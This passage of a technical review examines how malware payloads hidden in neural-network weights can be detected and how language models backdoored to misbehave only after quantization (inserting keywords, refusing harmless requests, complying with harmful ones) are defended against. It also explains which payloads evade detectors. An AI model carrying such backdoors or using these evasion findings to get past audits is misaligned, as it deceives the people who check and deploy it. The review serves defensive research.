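and its only solution is r = 1. The expected counts of a clean model thus point to a payload in every weight, which is the same mistake that the chi-square test makes. An actual run would probably give an even less useful answer. Chance alone would change the larger counts by 16 or more, while the numbers in the equation come from differences of 2 to 8, so the result would be mostly noise. RS analysis has the same problem, because random bytes are already what it expects to find after a full payload.

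### What happened when researchers ran these tests

StegExpose (Boehm, 2014), the best-known tool that combines the tests, averages the results of the chi-square test, sample-pair analysis, RS analysis and a related method called primary sets. Boehm tested it on 10,000 clean images and 5,200 with payloads, all from Flickr. Four hiding programs inserted the payloads, which averaged 13.8% of the image file's size.

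The table gives each test's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Some implementations often failed to return a result, and the combined score leaves out a test when it returns no result.

| Test | AUC | Files with a result |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 81.9% | 95.6% |
| Sample-pair analysis | 91.4% | 42.3% |
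| Primary sets | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| RS analysis | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Average of the four | 95.9% | 100% |

At the default threshold, the combined test detected 90.4% of the altered images and flagged 10.8% of the clean ones. The chi-square test did worst, probably in part because some of the hiding programs scattered their payloads across the image.

These figures apply to images in which the payload replaces the last bits more or less directly. *StegGNN* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.56 for StegExpose on pictures in which a neural network had hidden other pictures. The paper presents this as confirmation that its method doesn't simply put the secret picture in the last bits. So if a payload could be stored in some other way, a negative result from StegExpose is weak evidence that the image is clean.

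#### The one run on weights

StegExpose processes only image files, so a tester has to turn a model into an image first. *MalModel* (2024) appears to be the only published paper that reports doing this. The researchers hid malware in PNG images with OpenStego, and in a neural network with their own method. They then turned the network into a grayscale image and ran all four of StegExpose's tests to look for hidden information. They report that samples with malware scored clearly higher than clean images and were easy to distinguish from them.

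We can learn little from this comparison about detecting payloads in weights. A network displayed as a picture looks nothing like a photograph, and the calculation for random bytes suggests that such a picture could get a high score with or without malware. The useful comparison is between altered and clean networks converted to images in the same way. The type of conversion also matters, because rescaling each weight to one of 256 shades of gray would discard most low-order bits, while using the file's raw bytes as pixels would keep them all.

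*Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) and *StegaINR4MIH* (2024) both hide a working function inside a neural network, and both remark that almost all existing steganalysis tools are for images and other media. To look for the hidden function, the first paper compares the distributions of weights in networks with and without it, and the second trains a classifier.

Most research on detecting data hidden in weights has used trained detectors from the start. The survey *Overview of neural network model steganography* (2026) lists four studies whose titles are about detection in neural networks, and all four fitted a detector to example models. Gilkarov and Dubin's paper and *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias* are among the four, and each describes itself as the first work on the subject. No published trial has compared chi-square or sample-pair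 scores between large sets of clean and altered models, so the case against using these tests on float32 weights depends on arithmetic and on how the low-order bits compress.

#### Campbell's claim about statistical detection

*Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration* (Campbell, 2026) states that statistical analysis of low-order bits can detect payloads like those of StegoNet, the 2020 malware scheme. But the paper reports no such analysis, so it provides no evidence of how often one would detect a payload or flag a clean model.

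Campbell's experiments concern a different problem. Campbell built a neural network that performs AES encryption, with the secret key stored in the network's parameters. Two open-source scanners, Picklescan and ModelScan, look for dangerous code in model files and don't examine the values of the weights, so they found nothing in the network but correctly flagged a malicious control file. ModelScan skipped one version of the network because the scanner has no module for that file format.

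Campbell also proposes a tool that would search weights for structures typical of encryption, but leaves its full implementation and false-positive rate to later work. Tests of low-order bits would help little with this network because its parameters are small whole numbers, which leave the low-order bits of a float32 mantissa at zero. The pairs would be extremely uneven, so the chi-square test would classify the network as clean.

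### Where simple tests should work

Simple tests have the best chance when the tester knows that the low-order bits should be zero, as in float32 weights converted from bfloat16. If there are 1,000 such weights, all of them end in 0, so the pair contributes (1,000 − 500)² / 500 = 500 to the chi-square sum. A random payload in all of them would reduce this to about 0.5.

Even here, the chi-square test would miss a small payload. If only 1% of the weights carried payload bits, about 995 of 1,000 weights would still end in 0, and their contribution to the statistic would be about 490, which looks clean. Counting the 1s works better, because if every last bit should be 0, a single 1 shows that the file has changed. Counting them layer by layer would also show where the changes are, but not whether they came from a payload or from further training. The count is most useful for a file that is supposed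 to be an exact conversion of a known model.

The same approach should work for weights quantized and then restored to float32, because a random payload would quickly produce bit patterns that none of the allowed values have. The tester would need to know or work out the quantization scale factors.

An uncompressed, repetitive payload leaves the opposite kind of evidence, because it puts a pattern into bits that were nearly random. Suppose the last byte of each float32 weight holds one character of plain English text. The ASCII codes for "d" and "e" are 100 and 101, which differ only in the last bit. A 10,000-character English text contains roughly 350 d's and 1,000 e's, while 10,000 random bytes would contain about 39 of each code. The pair therefore adds about 156 to the chi-square sum, compared with about 0.5 in the clean model.

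To detect this payload, the tester would have to treat a large sum as the warning sign, which reverses the usual reading of the test. Text would also leave traces at other embedding depths. At a depth of 1 bit, for example, every eighth weight would end in 0, because each character's code starts with 0. Program files often contain repeated instructions and long runs of zeros, so uncompressed malware might be detectable in the same way.

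Compressing or encrypting the payload would remove most of this evidence, and compression is routine. Boehm compressed every payload in the StegExpose trial. Pruning and format conversion can also produce uneven counts, so a tester would have to rule them out before suspecting a payload.

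## Can a trained classifier tell altered weights from clean ones?

Trained classifiers have detected payloads in float32 weights at embedding depths where the chi-square test should fail, including one trial that used only the lowest 6 bits of each weight. But they probably succeeded mainly because the hidden files contained patterns. Compressed or encrypted files have almost no patterns, and researchers have not yet shown that a classifier can reliably detect such files at shallow depths.

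A classifier learns its rule from examples labeled "clean" or "altered", whereas a statistical test follows a rule that someone worked out beforehand. Researchers can therefore train a classifier without knowing in advance how a payload changes the weights, but the rule it learns may depend on an incidental feature of the examples, such as the particular file the researchers hid.

### The first classifiers

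Gilkarov and Dubin also trained the first classifiers of this kind in their study of small image networks, a 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2024. They had hoped to build a single detector for all architectures, but this didn't work well, so they trained a separate classifier for each collection of networks and each embedding depth.

The four collections differ in what the networks learned to recognize: objects in photographs (CIFAR10 and STL10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or house numbers (SVHN). The networks are tiny, with about 2,000 weights each, but the STL10 collection alone has about 50,000 of them. Gilkarov and Dubin made an altered copy of every network at each of the 23 depths, always with the same malware file. They then gave the classifiers one of three kinds of information:

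- **Reconstruction loss:** An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and restore it. If it has learned from the weights of ordinary networks, it should restore unusual weights less accurately, and the size of the error becomes the evidence.
- **Gradients:** These are the quantities that training uses to adjust a network. Gilkarov and Dubin calculated them for an input of all zeros, expecting altered networks to give unusual results.
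- **Raw weights:** The classifier receives every weight as a separate number.

The classifiers were combinations of decision trees, which sort examples by comparing numbers with thresholds. They were trained on 80% of the clean and altered networks and tested on the other 20%. The ranges below cover the four collections, using the type of classifier that did best with each kind of information. Random guessing would score 0.5.

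| Embedding depth | Reconstruction loss | Gradients | Raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.90–0.98 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.61–0.82 | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.44–0.87 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.49–0.55 | 0.20–0.70 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 18 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.86–1.00 |
| 17 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.39–0.93 |
| 16 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.16–0.47 |
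| 8 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.10 | 0.12–0.15 |
| 1 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11–0.15 |

Reconstruction loss works only at depths where the payload already damages the network. A follow-up study, *Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024), measured this damage. The house-number networks were 65% accurate both when clean and at 20 bits, but only 56% accurate at 22 bits and 43% at 23. Anyone who knew the expected accuracy could notice the drop by running the network. The raw weights were much more useful because they gave good results in all four collections from 18 bits upward, including depths at which the networks still worked normally.

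Gilkarov and Dubin also tried a detector that needs no altered examples. It flags any network whose reconstruction loss exceeds the average for clean networks by a set margin. At 23 bits its accuracy was 0.80 to 0.89, but labeling every network as altered would have given an accuracy of about 0.77, because the test set contained all of the altered networks and only 30% of the clean ones.

The published precision and recall figures for this detector also look wrong. At shallow depths, they are arithmetically impossible for such a test set unless the two columns were swapped. If they were, the detector flagged about half of the clean networks in three collections and more than 80% in the fourth.

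### Why some scores are far below chance

At shallow depths, the classifiers that used gradients or raw weights were right only 10% to 15% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so something must have biased them toward the wrong answer. Gilkarov and Dubin don't explain these scores, but the way they divided their data is a likely cause.

Every network appears twice, once clean and once altered, and at a depth of 1 bit the two copies are almost identical. Suppose that the researchers divided the copies at random. A copy in the test set then has an 80% chance that its twin is in the training data, under the opposite label. A classifier that has memorized its training data will match the copy to its twin and give the twin's label, which is wrong. In the other 20% of cases both twins are in the test set. The classifier gives them the same label and is right about one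 of them. The expected accuracy is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Random forest classifiers scored exactly this at a depth of 1 bit in all four collections, with both gradients and raw weights. The explanation is an inference, but it also fits the milder scores for reconstruction loss, because a single number can't identify a network well enough to match it with its twin.

If the explanation is right, the flaw made the classifiers look worse than they were. The baseline at shallow depths was about 0.10 instead of 0.5, so the 0.47 for digit networks at 16 bits probably reflects a real signal. If both copies of each network had been on the same side of the split, the raw weights might have given useful results somewhat below 18 bits. Even those results wouldn't show that the classifiers could detect a different payload, because the training and test networks all contained the same file.

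### Turning weights into pictures

A classifier that takes every weight as a separate input works for only one architecture and becomes impractical for networks with millions of weights. *Model X-Ray* avoids both problems by turning each network into a fixed-size image. The numbers here are from the 2024 preprint; Foundjem and colleagues cite a version from 2026.

A float32 weight occupies four bytes, and each byte can be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255. Gilkarov and Dubin made one square picture from the first byte of every weight, another from the second byte, and so on, then joined the four into a single image. The first quarter of the image shows the sign and most of the exponent, and the last quarter shows the final 8 mantissa bits, where a shallow payload would be. They then resized the image to 100 × 100 or 256 × 256 pixels.

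Two kinds of neural network classified these images. One was a fairly simple design for learning from very few examples. The other was SRNet, which was built to find hidden data in photographs and which *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a widely used baseline in image steganalysis.

Both networks learned to convert an image into a list of numbers that serve as its coordinates. Gilkarov and Dubin trained them on sets of three images, two with the same label and one with the other, to place the matching pair close together and the third image farther away. To classify a new model, they averaged the coordinates of the clean training images and, separately, those of the altered ones, then chose the label of the nearer average, or centroid. In their example, a model 0.27 from the clean centroid and 0.56 from the altered one counts as clean.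 They also tried giving each model the label of its nearest training image.

This approach needs very little training data. For the small STL10 networks, three clean models and their three altered copies were enough, while the earlier study used about 40,000 models. With the simpler network and centroids, accuracy stayed between about 0.85 and 1 from 8 to 18 bits, where the earlier classifiers had mostly failed.

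#### Results on well-known networks

The more realistic trial used well-known image classifiers from the Keras library. Gilkarov and Dubin again trained on clean and altered copies, using three networks with fewer than 10 million weights, and tested on five others of similar size. Copies of the same network could therefore no longer be split between the training and test sets. They repeated the training 50 times to see how much the results varied.

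When trained and tested at the same depth, SRNet classified every test model correctly at depths of 6 bits or more. The simpler network scored 0.9 to 1 at those depths. At 5, 4 and 3 bits the simpler network did best, with average scores of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. At 2 bits SRNet did best, but its scores of 0.55 to 0.65 were barely better than guessing. The abstract of *Model X-Ray* mentions successful detection "in some cases" at an embedding rate of 6%, which corresponds to 2 bits.

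Good detection results at 6 bits would be valuable because shallow payloads have little effect on the networks' performance. In the same study, overwriting 16 bits of every weight lowered these networks' accuracy on ImageNet by at most one percentage point. At 20 bits the damage was easier to notice, and the accuracy of one small network, MobileNetV3Small, fell from 68% to 5%. A detector that works only at 20 bits or more would therefore add little to an ordinary check of the model's performance.

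In practice a tester doesn't know the embedding depth, so Gilkarov and Dubin also tested each classifier at every depth. They combined the results into a weighted score:

score = ½ × (a₀ + Σ (24 − i) aᵢ / 276)

Here a₀ is the accuracy on clean models, aᵢ is the accuracy on models altered at a depth of i bits, and the sum runs from 1 to 23. Clean models make up half the score, and shallow payloads count for more than deep ones. A classifier that always answered "altered" would score 0.5. The best average was about 0.85, from SRNet trained at a depth of 4 bits. Gilkarov and Dubin point out that this score implies an accuracy of at least 70% on clean models, but the classifier could still flag almost a third of them as altered. The test included only five clean networks, so the true rate of false alarms is very uncertain.

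#### Larger networks and a different payload

Gilkarov and Dubin then applied the same classifiers to larger networks, with 10 to 100 million weights, containing a different payload made from three malware files. SRNet still classified every model correctly at 16 bits or more. It made some errors at 6 bits, and the study gives only a lower bound of 70% for its accuracy from 6 bits upward. The simpler network needed 9 bits to reach 70%.

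The size of the networks, their architectures and the payload all changed at once, so these results don't show which change made detection harder. But they show that a classifier trained on six small models can be of some use on much larger ones, and they suggest that the perfect score at 6 bits depended partly on testing with the malware file used in training.

SRNet has also had trouble with unfamiliar data in image steganalysis, the field it was designed for. In *AI-based image steganalysis under limited computational resources*, Uspenskyi and Bondarchuk (2025) report that its AUC fell to 0.348, worse than guessing, on a varied set of images. They attribute this to a tendency to learn artifacts specific to the training images.

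### The MaleficNet test

A classifier that recognizes altered weights in general should also work on other hiding methods. Gilkarov and Dubin tested this with MaleficNet, a 2022 scheme that spreads a faint signal across many weights instead of replacing their low-order bits. Their best classifiers reached a "mean accuracy" of 80%. They present this as evidence that training on ordinary low-order payloads can prepare a classifier for very different methods.

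The test set had 16 models, all based on three networks:

| Network | Clean models | Altered models | Accuracy of always answering "altered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| ResNet101 | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| All three | 3 | 13 | 81% |

If 80% were the share of all 16 models that a classifier labeled correctly, always answering "altered" would have done slightly better. But it can't be, because 80% of 16 isn't a whole number and the nearest possible scores are 75% and 81%. Gilkarov and Dubin describe mean accuracy elsewhere in the study as covering both clean and altered models. The figure is therefore probably the average of two rates:

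mean accuracy = ½ × (share of clean models labeled correctly + share of altered models labeled correctly)

With 3 clean and 13 altered models, this formula can produce all six of the published scores (64%, 67%, 71%, 79% and 80% twice), provided that the study rounded them down. Always answering "altered" would then score 50%, so 80% would be well above the baseline. The only combination that gives 80% and also meets the study's condition for inclusion is 3 of the 3 clean models and 8 of the 13 altered ones:

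½ × (3/3 + 8/13) = 80.8%

On this reading, the top classifiers flagged no clean models but missed 5 of the 13 models with malware.

The selection of these classifiers is a bigger problem. The study had 4,600 candidates, from 50 rounds of training, 23 depths, two kinds of network and two ways of assigning labels. Gilkarov and Dubin first tested them on the MaleficNet models and kept those with an accuracy of at least 60% on both clean and altered ones. From these they listed the six that did best on the ordinary low-order payloads, three for each way of assigning labels. They don't report how many candidates reached 60%.

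This test isn't difficult to pass. A classifier that flipped a coin for each model would have a 50% chance of labeling at least 2 of the 3 clean models correctly and about a 29% chance of labeling at least 8 of the 13 altered ones correctly, so it would meet both conditions about one time in seven. Gilkarov and Dubin chose the classifiers after seeing the MaleficNet results, so the scores probably overstate how well the same classifiers would do on new models.

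Two other details make the result less convincing. Every successful classifier was of the simpler kind and had trained at a depth of 1, 2 or 3 bits, where classifiers in this study often performed close to chance. The top classifier's weighted score on ordinary payloads was also unusually high, as Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge, at 87% compared with a typical range of about 75% to 80% for that kind. A fair test would run one classifier, chosen in advance, on new MaleficNet models, with many more clean networks for comparison.

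### What do the classifiers respond to?

A classifier could detect a payload because the hidden file has a recognizable pattern, or because the payload has disturbed a pattern found in clean weights. Compressing or encrypting the file removes most of its patterns but can't restore a pattern that the payload has overwritten in the weights.

There is a limit to what any classifier can achieve. Let P(x) be the probability that a clean model contains the bits x, and Q(x) the same probability for an altered model. If half of the models are clean, the best possible accuracy is

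½ + ¼ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

with the sum taken over every possible x. If the low-order bits of clean weights behaved exactly like fair coin flips, and the payload did too, P and Q would be the same and the limit would be 50%. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help.

The low-order bits of real weights are not perfectly even, so the question is how many weights a detector would need to notice the difference. The highest overwritten bit holds most of the evidence, because it's the least even. Suppose that the two values of this bit differ in likelihood by a small fraction δ. In clean weights, the more common value then has a share of about ½ + δ/4, and a random payload reduces the share to ½. With n weights, the share typically varies by 1/(2√n) through chance. For the difference to be three times as large as this, the detector needs

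n ≈ 36/δ²

weights. Each step down in depth halves δ and so multiplies the number of weights by four. For weights near 0.02 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, this gives:

| Embedding depth in float32 | δ | Weights needed to notice a random payload |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 900 |
| 20 | 5% | 15,000 |
| 18 | 1.2% | 240,000 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 4 million |
| 8 | 0.001% | 250 billion |
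| 6 | 0.0003% | 4 trillion |

These figures are rough, and a detector that made the best use of every weight would need somewhat fewer. But that can't explain how the trained classifiers succeeded with so few weights. The small networks in the first study have about 2,000 weights, a hundredth of what detecting a random payload would require at 18 bits. The well-known networks in *Model X-Ray* have up to 10 million, which is hundreds of thousands of times too few at 6 bits. The classifiers must have used either patterns in the payload or patterns in the clean weights that a smooth curve doesn't have, such as the zeros left by format conversion.

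#### One payload in every model

For the small networks, the payload is the more likely explanation. Gilkarov and Dubin put the same file into every network, starting at the first weight, and the networks in a collection all have the same architecture. At a depth of 18 bits, for example, the 500th weight ends in the same 18 bits in every altered network. Between 2^−6 and 2^−5, that weight can therefore take only 32 of the 8.4 million float32 values.

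At 23 bits, an altered weight can take only one value in that range, and at 16 bits it can take 128. A decision tree separates examples using thresholds, which is easier when the altered values are few and far apart. This could explain why accuracy with the raw weights fell so quickly below 18 bits. If so, the classifier might have missed a different file, or the same file in a different position.

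The pictures of these networks have the same weakness. With about 2,000 weights, each quarter of the picture is only 45 pixels wide, so almost all the detail survives resizing. At 8 bits or more, the payload fills the whole last byte of every weight, so the last quarter of the picture is identical in every altered network. A classifier only needs to recognize that one image. This would explain why six training models were enough and why *Model X-Ray* reports stable results from 8 bits upward.

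#### What remains after shrinking the picture

The well-known networks have different architectures, so the payload doesn't produce the same picture in each. They are also much larger. A network with 10 million weights produces a picture more than 6,000 pixels wide. When it is reduced to 256 × 256, each new pixel represents about 600 original ones. If the resizing averages them, it loses the individual bits but keeps the average brightness of each area.

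Average brightness depends on how many of the payload's bits are 1s. Random bytes have an average of 127.5. If q is the share of 1s in the payload, overwriting the lowest d bits of the last byte (for d up to 8) changes the average by

(2^d − 1) × (q − ½)

Suppose 40% of the payload's bits are 1s, which is plausible for a program that contains long runs of zeros. At a depth of 6 bits, the average brightness falls by 6.3 levels, about twice the chance variation in a single pixel after shrinking. At 2 bits it falls by only 0.3. This matches the general pattern in the results, where detection was perfect at 6 bits and close to guessing at 2. A random payload, in which half the bits are 1s, wouldn't change the average brightness at any depth.

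If the classifier relies on this, counting the 1s in each bit position might work as well as SRNet. *Model X-Ray* doesn't include that comparison. It mentions randomly generated payloads for networks with more than 300 million weights, but all the networks in its reported results are smaller. Running the same trial with a random payload would be the most direct way to settle the question.

#### A test with three kinds of file

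The best evidence comes from *Steganografija dirbtinių neuroninių tinklų parametruose ir jos aptikimas mašininio mokymosi metodais* (Žeromskas and Medvedev, 2026), a Lithuanian study that compared different kinds of payload. Žeromskas and Medvedev hid text documents, Windows programs and image files in well-known image classifiers, including vision transformers. No network or hidden file appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detectors couldn't succeed by memorizing one payload.

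They began with a simpler task, distinguishing bits taken from weights from bits taken from files. They cut both into strings of 2,000 bits and measured properties such as the share of 1s, the lengths of runs of identical bits, and how often each pattern of two or three bits occurred. The best classifier, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, correctly identified which of four sources a string came from 86.4% of the time. It recognized text and programs most reliably and most often confused image files with weights. That confusion would be expected if compressed files and clean low-order bits both look random, since most image formats compress their data.

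Next they examined groups of 1,024 consecutive float32 weights and asked whether each group contained a payload. The embedding depth was 1, 4 or 16 bits. XGBoost was right about 79.6% of the groups, but its success depended heavily on the hidden file:

| Hidden file | Altered groups that XGBoost missed |
|---|---|
| Text document | 1.8% |
| Windows program | 17% |
| Image | 50.8% |

The classifier missed half of the image files but hardly any of the text. If it had responded mainly to the loss of patterns in the clean weights, it should have detected all three kinds of payload about equally well. The difference is strong evidence that the classifier mostly recognizes the payload, and it contradicts Gilkarov and Dubin's assumption that the choice of file doesn't matter.

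XGBoost still did better than chance on image files. If half of the test groups were clean and the three kinds of file were equally common, its overall accuracy of 79.6% implies that it flagged about 18% of the clean groups, compared with 49% of those containing images. This may be because image files have some uncompressed parts, such as headers, or because some of the clean weights had patterns that a payload disturbed. The study doesn't show how much each contributed.

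Three neural networks that took the grid of bits as input did better, with accuracies of 83.8%, 87.6% and 90.2%. Žeromskas and Medvedev think this is because calculating a fixed set of properties discards information about how the bits are arranged. Their best network also identified the type of hidden file in 93.4% of altered groups, so the payloads must leave a recognizable pattern. Like XGBoost, the networks did worst on image files and on the payloads that changed the fewest bits.

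These accuracies are for small groups of weights, and a whole model provides far more evidence. A network with 100 million weights contains almost 98,000 such groups. If a payload fills many of them, a tester could compare the share of flagged groups with the share in similar clean models. This would help detect text or programs, but it would help little with an encrypted payload, because each group would contain almost no evidence that the classifier could use.

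Real malware varies widely in entropy. Foundjem and colleagues measured the entropy of the two malware files they used, on a scale from 0 to 1. A JavaScript file scored 0.603, while a compiled program scored 0.994, making it almost indistinguishable from random data by this measure. A classifier trained on files like the first could easily miss the second.

### Language models and 16-bit weights

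All these results come from image models with float32 weights. Gilkarov and Dubin suggest that their method could handle float16 by making a picture from the last byte of each weight, since the float16 mantissa has 10 bits, but they don't test this. Žeromskas and Medvedev also leave quantized formats and models for other tasks to later work.

Tests on large language models provide little evidence either way. *MEASER* (2025), a study of malware hidden in such models, checked whether the antivirus service VirusTotal and three model scanners would detect its payloads. These tools look for known malware and dangerous code, not for unusual weights. The hiding scheme also doesn't simply replace low-order bits, so the study provides little evidence of how well a classifier trained on language models would detect plain overwriting.

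Foundjem and colleagues used plain overwriting in BERT and RoBERTa, but they judged whether a payload was noticeable by how much it changed the weights and reduced the model's accuracy. Measuring the change in weights requires the original model, and anyone who has the original can detect changes by comparing the two files. Their results therefore don't show whether a trained classifier could find the payload in a model of unknown origin.

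In theory, language models in bfloat16 should be easier to check than the float32 models in these trials. The last bit of a bfloat16 mantissa has the same place value as the 17th bit from the end in float32, so its zeros and ones are split much less evenly. By the same calculation as before, about 1 million weights would be enough to detect a random payload that replaced the last bit of every weight, and about 60,000 if it replaced the last 3 bits. If the payload filled only a tenth of the weights, these numbers would rise a hundredfold, to 100 million and 6 million, which is still a small part of a model with billions of weights.

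The calculation assumes that the detector knows the exact shape of the clean distribution, which differs between layers and models. A classifier would have to learn that shape from clean examples and then recognize a deviation of a fraction of a percent. But the deviation would be there to learn from even if the payload was encrypted. In float32, the same embedding rate of about 6% would affect only the last 2 bits of each weight, and no existing model has enough weights to make a random payload in those bits detectable.

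## Can a test spot weights placed near quantization boundaries?

A model can behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. A tiny shift can move a weight across a quantization boundary and change the value it rounds to, so one possible test is to look for unusually many weights near those boundaries.

Such a boundary audit is simple to run, but what seems to be the only published comparison found nothing unusual in models that misbehaved after quantization. Defenders have had more success changing the rounding or testing the quantized model itself.

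### How a boundary audit works

The tester first applies the intended quantization method to find the allowed values. With ordinary rounding, the boundaries lie halfway between adjacent allowed values. Common methods scale these values separately for each block of weights, so a weight of 0.03 may be close to a boundary in one block and far from one in another.

For each weight, the tester then calculates

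d = distance to the nearest boundary / half the width of the quantization cell

The value of d is 0 at a boundary and 1 in the middle of a cell. With the allowed values −0.1, 0 and 0.1 from the earlier example, d is 0.002 for a weight of 0.0499 and 0.4 for a weight of 0.03.

Finally, the tester calculates the share of weights with a d below a cutoff such as 0.02 and compares it with the share in clean models. If weights are spread evenly within their cells, about 2% will fall below this cutoff by chance.

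Suppose the share in clean models is 1.9% and the tester examines 1,000,000 weights. The expected count is 19,000, and chance variation is about

√(1,000,000 × 0.019 × 0.981) ≈ 137 weights

A share of 2.0% would mean 1,000 extra weights near the boundaries. That is more than seven times the chance variation, so it would be statistically significant.

### Why clean models set the threshold

The calculation assumes that all clean models have the same underlying share, which is almost certainly false. In a model with 4 billion weights, chance variation is only about 0.0002 percentage points, so even trivial differences are statistically significant, and nearly any two clean models would fail a test based on sampling noise alone.

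A usable threshold therefore has to be based on how much clean models vary. If their shares typically differ from the 1.9% average by 0.1 percentage points, a share of 2.0% is ordinary, however many weights the tester counts. To flag only models at least three times that far above the average, the tester would need a threshold of 2.2%, or 3,000 more weights per million than average.

Nobody seems to have measured this variation across a large set of clean models. Format conversion could make it large. Suppose someone quantizes a model to multiples of 0.05 and restores it to float32, and a tester then audits it for a coarser format that allows only −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Every weight of 0.05 will lie exactly on a boundary, so the model would look very suspicious even though nobody had tampered with it.

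The number format also affects the test. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, a typical 8-bit scheme has allowed values about 0.0004 apart. Neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so only about three possible weights there round to each allowed value. The measured share of weights near boundaries then depends partly on how the two sets of values line up, so a float32 model would be a poor comparison for a bfloat16 one.

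### What the published comparison found

Liu and Yan (2026) found in *AGENTQ* that the share of weights near quantization boundaries was 0.019 in both clean and altered models. Two other weight statistics also matched, and a third nearly did, at 3.50 and 3.49.

A model can therefore misbehave after quantization without its weights crowding near quantization boundaries. Liu and Yan checked only two base models, with about 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, and altered both in the same way, so crowding could still occur in other cases.

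In some cases, the main model's weights may be unchanged because the attack is in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger base model for a particular task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, studied adapters that worked properly with a full-precision base model but made harmful decisions with a quantized one. The base models were genuine, so auditing their weights would not have revealed the attack. The adapters looked ordinary too. In three pairs of clean and altered adapters, a standard measure of the weights' overall size differed by less than 1%.

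### Rounding some weights the other way

A weight near a boundary has a large rounding error whether it is rounded up or down. In the example above, rounding 0.0499 to 0 gives an error of 0.0499, and rounding it to 0.1 gives an error of 0.0501. A defender can therefore round many such weights to the slightly farther value while adding little error, which may disrupt a behavior that depends on ordinary rounding. This works even if weights aren't crowded near boundaries, and the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone has tampered with the model.

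Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, introduced an early defense of this kind, called EFRAP. They first tried simply reversing the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors in a small image classifier. This nearly eliminated the hidden behavior, but at 4 bits the classifier's accuracy varied widely and sometimes fell sharply. EFRAP therefore looks for rounding decisions that minimize two quantities together:

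Σ E × D(r, 1 − r₀) + (Wx − Q(W)x)²

E is a weight's rounding error, r₀ is its ordinary rounding decision (1 for up, 0 for down) and r is the new decision. D measures how far r is from the opposite of r₀, so the first term favors reversing the ordinary decision, especially where the error is large. The second term keeps each layer's output on ordinary inputs x close to its full-precision output. A third term, omitted here, pushes each decision toward 0 or 1.

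Li, Cai and colleagues tested EFRAP on ResNet-18 image classifiers with three kinds of alteration, two datasets, and 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Without a defense, the quantized classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for 96% to 100% of images that contained a secret mark. EFRAP reduced this rate to 0.5% to 4.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose in all 12 settings. EFRAP needed 1% of the clean data, without labels, and took about seven minutes on one graphics card for the larger dataset.

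*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) reported less favorable results. EFRAP worked well in most settings, but the attack still succeeded 47% of the time in one 8-bit VGG13 classifier and 39% of the time in one 4-bit MobileNetV2. The paper proposes a rival defense, QVec, but both results came from combinations of network, data and alteration that Li, Cai and colleagues had not tested. EFRAP was designed for image classifiers, not for language models, where small errors can build up as the model generates text.

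#### QVec and the outer part of the cell

QVec moves every weight away from its rounded value and then quantizes the model again:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Q(W) is the rounded weight, and α controls the size of the shift. With an α of 0.3, a weight of 0.03 moves to 0.039 and still rounds to 0. A weight of 0.04 moves to 0.052 and rounds to 0.1 instead of 0.

Yang and colleagues describe the shift as subtracting a "malicious task", but it can also be seen as a change to the rounding rule. The formula multiplies each rounding error by 1 + α. If the allowed values are evenly spaced, a weight crosses into the next cell when its original error is more than 1/(1 + α) of half the cell's width. At an α of 0.3, that is the outer 23% of each half of the cell, so about 23% of the weights in an ordinary model would round to their second-nearest value. This helps explain why QVec can reduce a model's general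 ability.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, a quantized Gemma-2B language model inserted an attacker's chosen keyword into 80% to 93% of its answers. QVec lowered this to 0.07%, the same rate as at full precision. But in one 4-bit format, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 38.9 to 31.9. QVec was less effective against unnecessary refusals, which it reduced from 61% to 10% in the worst case.

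Choosing α is difficult in practice. Yang and colleagues search for values that preserve accuracy and, if they have examples of the hidden behavior, choose the value that suppresses it best. A defender usually has no such examples. In one image test, no value met the stricter accuracy requirement, so the procedure left the model unprotected.

#### A comparison on language models

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defenses without tuning them to each attack. The tests covered four language models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights, three ways of altering them and three hidden behaviors: inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Each defense therefore has 36 success rates, each averaged over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

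The table shows the highest of these rates and the range of changes in MMLU scores across the four models. The last column shows results from a separate test with a different alteration, which distorts the allowed values themselves.

| Defense | Highest success rate | Change in MMLU, points | Success rate when allowed values are distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 68% |
| Random noise added before rounding | 11% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 59% |
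| QVec | 6% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 66% |
| FlipGuard | 33% | −2.9 to −0.4 | Not reported |
| QuantGuard | 63% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69% |
| ReQOR, full version | 11% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |
| ReQOR, small version | 12% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 7% |

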